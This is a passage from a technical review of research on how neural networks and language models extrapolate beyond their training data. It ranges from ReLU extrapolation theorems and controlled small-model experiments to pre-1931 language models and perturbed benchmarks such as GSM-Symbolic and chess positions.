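Their experiments with images gave similar results. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and varied the number of dimensions by cropping or shrinking the pictures. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they added dimensions. It became negligible well before the full number of dimensions, which is 150,528 for an ImageNet picture. The share also fell quickly when they used learned features instead of pixels. They picked features at random from the 512 produced by a network trained on ImageNet. With 10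 features, 90 percent of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull, compared with 26 percent for 20 features and 1 percent for 30.

Image classifiers are nevertheless accurate on these test sets, so the claim that learned systems fail outside their training data is either wrong or needs a different definition of "outside".

There are good reasons to define interpolation differently. If 360 training points are spaced one degree apart around a circle, a new point on the circle halfway between two neighbors lies outside the hull by about 0.00004 of the radius. But its angle is between theirs, so most people would call predicting it interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues tested data along a one-dimensional path that winds through several dimensions, and found that the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grows exponentially. They conclude that the number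 of dimensions the path spans is what matters, but one could also conclude that the hull is the wrong test for interpolation.

Points inside the convex hull of the training data can also look unlike the training examples. The average of a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry is a double exposure that resembles neither, but it lies in the hull of any collection that contains both. A picture slightly brighter overall than every training picture lies outside the hull, though it should be easy to recognise.

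Other researchers define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly all the inputs that the distribution could produce. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) note in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* that the two definitions are not fully compatible. A new photograph from the same source as the training set is within the support, even if it is outside the hull. The image experiments used test pictures of that kind, so they do not show how a model performs on pictures from a different source. Balestriero and colleagues argue only that the hull poorly predicts how well a model will do.

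### Straight lines beyond the data

For one common type of network, it is possible to prove what happens far from the data. Its units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output max(0, z): the input z if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Each unit adds one bend to an otherwise straight line. Four units are enough to pass through the five points of y = x² from the regression example:

f(x) = 1 + 3·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) + 2·max(0, x − 3) + 2·max(0, x − 4)

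This gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 at the training points, and 6.5 at x = 2.5, where the true value is 6.25. Past x = 4, every unit is switched on, so the output is a straight line that rises by 9 each time x increases by 1. At x = 10 it gives 70 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives 880 instead of 10,000. Adding more units between 1 and 5 would make the fit there smoother, but the line would still be straight after the last bend.

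A network could in principle place some bends beyond the data and follow the parabola for longer. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether ordinary training does this. They analysed an idealised two-layer ReLU network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. For such a network, a known mathematical equivalence determines which function training will produce. They proved that along any ray from the origin, the slope of that function approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Roughly, this happens because the output is a straight line between the points where units switch on or off, and fewer units can still switch as the input moves farther out.

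Real networks are finite, so Xu and colleagues also trained many of them with different depths, widths and training settings. Just outside the training range, a straight line fitted to a network's predictions along a ray had an R² above 0.99. Wu and colleagues later extended the theorem to networks with more layers.

The strongest form of the claim is therefore correct for plain ReLU networks and curved targets. Such a network will eventually fail as a familiar input moves beyond its training range, and more examples from within that range will not prevent this.

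### Networks whose structure fits the task

The same analysis shows that a ReLU network can learn a linear rule and extrapolate it indefinitely, provided the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues allowed only positive values for some inputs, or held one input constant, errors outside the training range became much larger. They suggest this is one reason accidental correlations do harm. For example, if every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the data contain no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

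A network can also extrapolate curved rules if it has a suitable curve built in. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer network with the same units did not, because repeated squaring introduces higher powers. Wu and colleagues proved that networks which multiply their internal values together extrapolate as polynomials instead of straight lines. In both cases the designer built in the curve, much as the analyst did by adding x² to the regression.

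The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest route through a network of roads by repeating one step. For each town, it takes each neighbouring town's distance from the start, adds the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. Taking the minimum makes this rule nonlinear, but the addition inside it is linear.

Xu and colleagues tested graph neural networks on finding shortest routes. These networks pass information between neighbouring points of a graph and apply the same small learned network at each point. In most of them, each point adds up what it receives from its neighbours, so the small network has to imitate taking a minimum, which it does only within its training range. If the designer builds in the minimum, the small network only has to add two numbers. Networks with the minimum built in extrapolated far better to graphs with unfamiliar sizes, shapes and road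 lengths.

Changing the inputs can also improve extrapolation. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity. Given only masses and positions, the network had to learn an inverse-square law, and it did poorly on masses and distances outside its training range. They then supplied the gravitational term for each pair of bodies, calculated from the same masses and positions. This added no information, but it made the remaining task nearly linear, and the network extrapolated better.

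These successes involve somewhat more than new values, because a larger road network is also a new arrangement of familiar parts. A sceptic can reply that people did the difficult part by choosing the minimum or the gravitational term. Xu and colleagues agree that making such choices usually takes expert knowledge or a long search through designs. They suggest, but do not prove, that pretraining on a broad collection of unlabelled data might supply useful non-linear features without an expert.

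### The criterion in *Exactness at Inference*

In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues proposed that, in all such cases, a system generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process on every permitted input. A computer that multiplies x by itself meets the condition for y = x², apart from rounding, but a chain of straight segments does not, however closely it follows the curve.

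The condition also applies inside the data. Where the target curves, a straight segment of width h differs from it by up to h²·M/8, where M is the largest second derivative. For x² with bends one unit apart, this is 0.25, the error at x = 2.5 above. Rocha and colleagues trained networks of fixed size on between 5 and 150 points of this curve. With more data, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the improvement came mainly from better placement of the bends.

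Their most useful measurements concern smooth units, which many current models use in place of ReLU. They trained networks on y = x² between −3 and 3 and tested them out to −6 and 6. The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The network with sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 9, the value at the edge of the data.

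GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, invites another wrong guess. A single GELU unit computes x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The unit rises almost in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other, so one might expect a network of them to do the same. But a network can also contain units that face the other way, and

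GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·(2Φ(x) − 1)

which approaches |x| on both sides. In the trained network, 34 of the 64 units faced one way and 30 the other. Its slopes far from the data were 5.50 and −5.93, and at x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 networks that they trained to check this, 14 grew without limit on both sides. Smooth units therefore do not remove the problem that Xu and colleagues found, though between −6 and 6 the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two.

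The criterion also explains why a ReLU network trained on y = |x|, which is made of two straight pieces, extrapolates with almost no error. The data must also reveal the whole rule, so a network that can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth will not continue it correctly if the training data contains only three.

In a harder test, the target was sin(x² + y²), and the training points came from a limited range of distances from the origin. At greater distances, a group of six neural networks had average errors above 4, although the function always stays between −1 and 1. A program that searched through formulas found the correct one, but people had again supplied an essential part by including sine among the operations it could use. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula.

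Rocha and colleagues apply the same idea to rules about individuals, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". If a model stores a separately fitted list of numbers for each person, it has no list for a new person, so it cannot apply the rule to them. They acknowledge that other neural designs can handle new individuals because they represent relationships separately from identities.

They say that the criterion is not a theorem. A high score on unfamiliar cases would not refute it, because they would still ask whether the predictions were exact and whether they would survive a shift chosen to break them. This is stricter than most practical uses require. An engineer, for example, might be satisfied with an error of 1 percent at twice the training range. The criterion helps predict where errors will eventually grow, but it gives little idea of how far a model remains useful before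 they do.

### Pretrained models, written reasoning and tools

None of these results concerns new concepts, since each takes the possible inputs and outputs as given. They also apply poorly to today's language models. The theorem about rays applies to inputs that grow in numerical size, but a language model receives a million as a few familiar tokens, and the numbers that represent those tokens inside the model need not be larger than those for ten. Most such models also rescale their internal values at every layer. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim about unbounded errors to networks without such rescaling and with unbounded outputs. They cite experiments in which networks with many inputs, including transformers (the design behind most language models), failed differently, drifting towards a constant guess on unfamiliar data.

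The theorems also describe a single calculation from input to output, whereas a language model can write out intermediate steps and read them back. Long multiplication, for example, breaks an unfamiliar product into many small, familiar ones. Rocha and colleagues warn that small errors can grow from one stage to the next. Writing symbols changes this, because if a model assigns the correct digit a probability of 98 percent and writes that digit, it passes on no error. A wrong digit still carries forward. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time and nothing checks the work, a chain of 1,000 independent steps is entirely right only 37 percent of the time.

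Tools make a bigger difference. A model that cannot reliably square large numbers can write a one-line program that squares numbers of almost any size. This meets the criterion in *Exactness at Inference*, which allows a neural network to propose a program as long as running the program computes the answer. The remaining question is whether the model can find the right program for an unfamiliar problem.

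No theorem here settles that question, or whether training on a large body of text produces general procedures rather than fitted curves. Researchers have studied the second question by training small models from scratch on data they fully control. Some of these models are transformers that learn to do regression on examples in their prompt.

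## Experiments that control everything a model has seen

When a commercial language model solves a problem that looks unfamiliar, outsiders can rarely tell whether that problem, or one much like it, was in its training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) cites research that found serious contamination in HumanEval and MBPP, two popular collections of programming exercises. Testing a model on exercises published after its training ended avoids exact copies, but outsiders still can't measure how much those exercises differ from training text they haven't seen.

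Some researchers generate all the training data themselves and train a small model on nothing else. They can then prove that a test case is new, measure how much it differs from the training data, and change one feature of that data at a time. But the models and tasks are much simpler than the ones people care about.

### Recognising a known task or solving a new one

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The model might be working out the task from the examples or only recognising one from its training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, distinguished these possibilities using linear regression, where they could calculate how a model would behave in each case.

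In Raventós and colleagues' set-up, a task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. Each example has eight random numbers, x, and an output, y, computed by multiplying each number by its coefficient, adding the results, and then adding a little noise. A prompt holds up to 16 examples of one task, and a transformer predicts each output from the examples before it. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a bell-shaped distribution and trained the transformer on 128 million prompts that used only those tasks. They then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

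They compared the transformer with two methods. The first assumes that the hidden task must be one of the training tasks. It gives each training task a weight proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the sum of the squared errors that the task makes on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise (here 0.25). It then averages the tasks using these weights. No method can do better on the training tasks. The second method, ridge regression, is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. It allows any coefficients, and no method can do better on new tasks.

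For example, suppose the training tasks were lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 4, and the prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line with slope 2. Slope 1 has a total squared error of 5 and slope 4 has 20, so the first method puts practically all the weight on slope 1 and predicts 3 at x = 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and predicts 5.7, close to the correct 6. More examples from the same line would bring the ridge prediction closer to 6, but the first method would still predict 3.

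With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the first method, doing very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by training on more prompts without adding tasks. The extra prompts made the transformer more like the first method below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where its predictions on new tasks were close to the best possible.

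This is surprising because the first method has the lowest possible training error however many tasks there are. Above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks but did slightly worse on the objective it was trained on. Too little training does not seem to be the reason, since a smaller model's threshold stayed the same when Raventós and colleagues trained it four times as long. Blurring together tasks that the transformer could not tell apart does not explain the result either, because the transformer also beat a version of the first method with the best possible amount of blur. The researchers suspect that something in the training process favours the general solution, but they have not identified it.

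The new tasks differ less from the training tasks than the paper's phrase "fundamentally new" suggests. Every task is a linear rule with coefficients drawn from the same distribution, so only the values are new. With eight coefficients, most new tasks lie inside the convex hull of the training tasks. With 32, it would take at least tens of millions of training tasks for the hull to contain a typical new task, yet the transformer came close to ridge regression with about one million. The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight coefficients to about 2¹⁶ with 32, though the number needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

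### Programs at a measured distance from the training set

To test new combinations, Voigt and colleagues listed every formula that uses x, the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, with at most six operations. After discarding invalid formulas, they had about 7 million, each a small program. A transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that produces the outputs from the inputs. An answer counts as correct only if it matches all 1,000 pairs.

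They measured the distance between two programs in two ways. For behaviour, they ran each program on a fixed grid of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and compressed the result to 32 numbers. They then took the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, so x and x + x, which trace the same shape, are at distance zero. For structure, they drew each program as a tree of operations, counted its small fragments, and compressed the counts in the same way. Two programs that share many fragments are close in structure even if their outputs differ.

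They then built training sets of a million programs, chosen to vary in structure, in behaviour, or in both, and tested each model on held-out programs chosen in each of these ways. The table gives the percentage of programs that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Training set varied in | Test set varied in both | Test set varied in behaviour | Test set varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
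| Structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The training sets were the same size, so the differences come from which programs they contained. Voigt and colleagues report that diverse sampling raised success outside the training distribution from about 10 percent to about 19 percent (second and third rows). The gain over the model trained for variety in structure was smaller, and the diverse model did much worse than the specialist on the test set varied in behaviour. Variety made performance more even across test sets but somewhat lowered the best score.

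These test sets differ from the training sets mainly in how often each kind of program appears. In a stricter experiment, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the 80 percent of programs nearest the centre of the full set. They trained a model only on programs inside the boundary, then tested it on programs from both sides. When they drew the boundary by behaviour, the model solved 13.1 percent of the test programs both inside and outside it. When they drew it by structure, the model solved 18.8 percent inside and 13.0 percent outside.

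They conclude that transformers struggle badly with new structures, and describe their models' generalisation as a kind of "fuzzy behavioral retrieval". Their finding that a model tested on a different distribution solved programs closer to its training set than those it failed on supports this. But retrieval alone cannot explain the 13.1 percent outside the behaviour boundary. Programs that compute the same function have the same position, so none of the training programs could have been a correct answer. The model must have combined known operations in a way its training set did not contain. Some of the drop for new structures may also come from difficulty, since unusual programs could be harder to recover even for a model trained on similar ones.

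Larger models did better in every test, but each equal gain required multiplying the computation by the same factor, and the gap for new structures did not close.

### Letter puzzles with a handful of tasks

The program-writing models had to produce an answer directly. Language models usually do better when they first write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that the method works only near the training distribution. They trained models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. In each problem, the model applies two operations in a row and writes the intermediate string before the answer.

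The models got everything right on the pairs of operations used in training. Zhao and colleagues then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The models got the intermediate string right every time but the final answer almost always wrong, so only 0.01 percent of the responses were entirely correct. In training, the alphabet shift had always followed a first step of that kind, so a model could get those examples right either by following the second instruction or by shifting the alphabet regardless of it. This resembles the problem in the previous section, where the camels always stood in deserts.

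In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained models on one order of the two different operations and tested them on the other. The models got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong. They had apparently carried out the operations in the order they were trained on, which gave the right answer because both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. The researchers reasonably take this as a warning that written steps may not match the prompt's instructions.

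Models also did worse when the length or format of the problems changed. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the result had four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps could not solve problems with more or fewer. Random changes to the prompt also worsened performance, especially inserted symbols. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations had a larger effect than changes to the surrounding words.

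Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the puzzles. These results address the criticism that the models in such experiments are too small to represent the systems people use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that artificial strings lack the richness of natural language, and that they could not measure how much a test differs from the undisclosed training data of commercial models.

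The shortage of tasks is a more serious weakness. Even a model with 3 billion parameters can fit its data perfectly by memorising three procedures if it trains on only three pairs of operations. The regression transformers also failed on new tasks when they had trained on only a few, and training on tens of thousands of different tasks was enough to make them succeed. Zhao and colleagues attribute their models' failures to distance from the training data. They prove an upper limit on a model's error that rises with that distance, but the limit allows larger errors far from the data without requiring them.

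When Zhao and colleagues added examples from the missing task, at a share of about 0.015 percent, the models quickly learned to do it. The researchers see this as more evidence that models depend on patterns in their data. It also suggests that the models already had most of the skill, because so few examples could hardly have taught them the operations from scratch.

Models can also have difficulty when the kind of rule changes. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2024 in which transformers that had learned to do regression from a prompt had difficulty with novel functions. Training on varied tasks from one family therefore does not guarantee success on another.

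### New images from old patches

Image generators also produce something new because they fall short of the best possible score on their training objective. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training pictures. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the puzzle that a perfectly trained diffusion model could only reproduce its training set. The best possible noise remover for a finite set of pictures compares the noisy image with every training picture and moves it towards a weighted average of them. The weights follow the same exponential formula as the first method in the regression experiment, with distance between images in place of prediction error. As the image gets closer to one training picture, that picture's weight grows,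 which moves the image closer still, until it becomes a copy.

Kamb and Ganguli trace the originality of real models to two restrictions in convolutional networks, a common design for images. Such a network adjusts each pixel using only a small patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best noise remover that obeys these restrictions. If it only has to apply the same rule everywhere, it can only produce shifted copies of training pictures. If it is only restricted to small patches, it can combine patches from different training pictures, but each patch has to stay in its original position. Under both restrictions, a patch can come from any position in a training picture.

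The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together where they meet. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the picture. Ten choices for each of 16 regions would give 10¹⁶ combinations, but in many of them neighbouring patches wouldn't fit together.

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula's predictions with the output of trained networks, image by image. The formula needs no training, only a patch size for each stage of the process, which they set by comparison with the networks. For the best network on each of four sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces), the median r² between predicted and generated images was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also reproduces a well-known fault of image generators, figures with the wrong number of limbs. This happens because the patches are small late in the process, so distant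 parts of a figure develop independently.

The moderate claim, that learned systems cannot handle new combinations, is clearly wrong here, because the networks make pictures far from any training example and the theory explains how. But the pieces they combine all come from the training pictures, and nothing in the process resembles a new concept. The theory is less complete for more powerful networks. For networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other, the median r² on the everyday objects was only about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli think attention helps turn the mosaic into coherent objects, but the theory does not yet explain in detail how.

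### Can small models stand for large ones?

These experiments give little reason to think that size alone removes the problem. Both small and large models failed the letter puzzles. In the regression experiments, the smaller transformer began to solve new tasks when trained on between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, whereas the larger one needed more than 16,384, probably because a larger model can store more tasks separately and so can keep relying on storage as the number of training tasks grows.

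But large language models also train on far more varied data, which may put them well above any such threshold. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their variety, so nobody knows how many tasks such a model has practised. Voigt and colleagues suggest that large models succeed because internet-scale training data contains a close match for almost any test problem, so their apparent reasoning may often be interpolation. Their experiments cannot test this, because they include no model trained on that much data. Voigt and colleagues also did not let their models write out intermediate steps, as current programming systems do.

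Successes in small models are more conclusive than failures. One transformer that solves unseen regression tasks refutes the claim that no trained model can do so. A failure on letter puzzles shows only that one kind of training was insufficient, and it is weaker evidence about a model trained on mathematics, code and a large share of the world's writing. Small experiments are most useful for explaining causes, such as how too few training tasks or a coincidence in the training data can make a model fail.

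### Language models that stop at a past date

Researchers can partly control what a much larger model has read by training it only on documents from before a cut-off date. If every document dates from before 1931, later discoveries should be absent, and researchers can test whether the model reaches them by itself. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*). Telling a current model to forget what came later is not a reliable substitute, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

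*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, one of the largest such models. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The published tests are much more modest than Hassabis's proposal. In the most direct one, models of this kind saw a few example programs in the prompt and then had to write short programs in Python, a language from decades after the cut-off. The score was the share of problems a model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The models trained on old text scored far lower than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but they improved slowly with size.

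All of their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. The prompt supplied the language and nearly all of the answer, so the decoding program is at most a new combination, but web examples of the solution could not have helped.

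These models have also been tested on how well they predict descriptions of later events, measured by −log p, the error a language model minimises in training. Talkie's error rose for events after its cut-off, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also reports a rise after the cut-off, for a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The error of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed comparatively flat across the whole period. This is evidence that the cut-off largely keeps later knowledge out of a model, but it does not show whether the model could arrive at a later idea.

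The cut-off does not work perfectly. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because misdated documents and modern introductions to old books got past its filter. The standard version of *GPT-1900*, a smaller model, also includes some later data, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version without it. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to build a small model with only pre-Copernican astronomy. Too few old texts were available to teach it general English, so the training data also included later books, and filtering by catalogue information was not enough to remove modern astronomy from them.

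Further training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern ideas out by building every training answer from words in a historical source, plus a short list of common function words. One version of *GPT-1900* went through reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. It has a physics score of 0.58, according to its card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Even a high score would not show independent discovery, because people who knew the later physics picked out the observations that mattered.

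The models are also weak by current standards, so their failures are poor evidence of what a stronger system could do. On the easier part of a school science test, Luo and colleagues measured 43 percent for their model and 56 percent for talkie, compared with 77 percent for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either. Some of the gap comes from questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930, and some from poor scans. In controlled tests by Levine and colleagues, training on raw machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions. They estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text could be collected, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model with a 1911 cut-off would have less text to train on, and removing documents to prevent leaks would reduce it further.

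## Testing finished language models on altered and unfamiliar tasks

An ordinary test score may partly reflect recall, because the training data may contain the test questions or their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and can solve a share a of the others by itself. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)a

With c = 0.3 and a = 0.5, a model that can really solve half of such questions scores 65 percent.

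Researchers can work around this by changing a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong, or by inventing tasks that nobody has published. Neither method is completely reliable, because the altered version may still appear in the training data, and the model may have been trained on puzzles of the same kind as the invented ones.

If an alteration makes memory useless without making the question harder, the score falls by c(1 − a), to a. In the example, that is a drop of 15 points. For a model with a = 0.95, the drop is only 2.5 points even if it has memorised half the questions. A small drop therefore shows that a model did not need to remember the answers, but is weak evidence of whether it had seen them.

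### Familiar tasks under changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven familiar tasks, each with one assumption changed. One task was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In base 11, for example, the last digits of 25 + 68 add up to thirteen, which is one eleven and two, so the answer ends in 2 and 1 is carried. Then 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 92. A model that falls back on ordinary base-10 arithmetic answers 93.

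When told to work step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 percent of sums right in base 10, 56.5 percent in base 11 and 38.6 percent in base 9. It mostly understood the instruction to use base 9, since it could give the next number in that base 90 percent of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, which is closer to the usual base 10. This suggests that its accuracy depended on how often a base appears in text.

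GPT-4's accuracy also dropped on other tasks. It judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8 percent accuracy, but this fell to 53.6 percent when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. Guessing would get half right. Accuracy fell less on logic problems rewritten to have false premises, from 98.8 to 82.7 percent.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combined some general ability with narrow procedures tied to the usual conditions. Their follow-up supports the claim of general ability. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples could not have supplied the answers. The model could carry out most of the procedure but did not do so reliably when given only the instruction.

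Later models did better on this kind of task. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solved every problem in a small test with numbers in other bases. However, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that still reasoned from the ordinary mathematical rule when given a problem that changed it.

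### School problems with new numbers and a distraction

GSM8K is a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, as would happen if the original questions had been in their training data.

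"GSM-Symbolic" also tests models on math problems with added statements that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
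|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The middle column is weak evidence for this. If o1-preview's true accuracy is 92.7 percent, chance alone would typically shift its score on 100 questions by 2.6 points, and the observed difference is 3.3 points. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

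Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant statements, where the drops are far too large to be chance. Some of these errors may come from a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants, since school problems rarely mention a number that the pupil should ignore. But the models learned to guess this way from typical problems, and the guess fails on unusual ones.

Stronger models can also get school arithmetic problems wrong for causes that have little to do with reasoning. *GSM-Agent* (2025) describes a version of GSM8K in which a model has to search for the facts before it can calculate. OpenAI's o3 scored 68 percent and GPT-5 67 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38 percent. Gemini made about three rounds of searches per problem, compared with ten for GPT-5 and thirteen for o3, so it probably often stopped searching before it had the facts it needed.

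### Chess positions at three levels of familiarity

In chess, researchers can vary how familiar a problem is without changing any rule. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
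- Intermediate positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them appears in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

Each model read a text description of the board and proposed a move. A chess engine measured how much the move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves.

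| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 (2025), minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025), minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), extended reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

(The GPT rows use moves written as start and target squares, and the last two rows use standard chess notation. A length limit cut off 200 of Claude's 500 answers on unfamiliar positions. Without those, its rate there is 54.3 percent.)

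The quality of play fell too. Without extra reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves in unfamiliar positions were no better than random ones. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network trained by self-play, lost an average of only about half a pawn per move in its worst category, so a learned system can play these positions with some skill.

Pleiss and colleagues put most weight on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. But the three sets of positions differ in more than familiarity. The player to move is in check in 54 percent of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4 percent of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal replies. In one example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture a piece with its knight while its king was under attack. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 percent of the unfamiliar positions where it was in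 check and in 0.9 percent of the others, so almost all of its illegal moves in unfamiliar positions came when it was in check. When the researchers left out positions in check, the models without extra reasoning still made illegal moves more often as positions became less familiar, but the increase was smaller.

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77 percent in familiar positions, 85 percent in intermediate ones and 65 percent in unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the reduction per 1,000 tokens of reasoning fell from 22.5 percent in familiar positions to 3.8 percent in unfamiliar ones. This measure is misleading because GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one, so even perfect play in the unfamiliar positions would have reduced the loss by only 5.9 percent per 1,000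 tokens. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar positions need more reasoning, which considerably reduces the model's loss but doesn't eliminate it.

No people attempted these positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite a study in which both novices and experts made errors less than 1 percent of the time when spotting checks in an unfamiliar notation, a much simpler task. The experiment is good evidence that these models relied heavily on familiar patterns when answering quickly, but much weaker evidence of a fixed limit, because moderate reasoning eliminated illegal moves in positions that were absent from the database but still resembled ordinary chess.

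### Puzzles that grow longer

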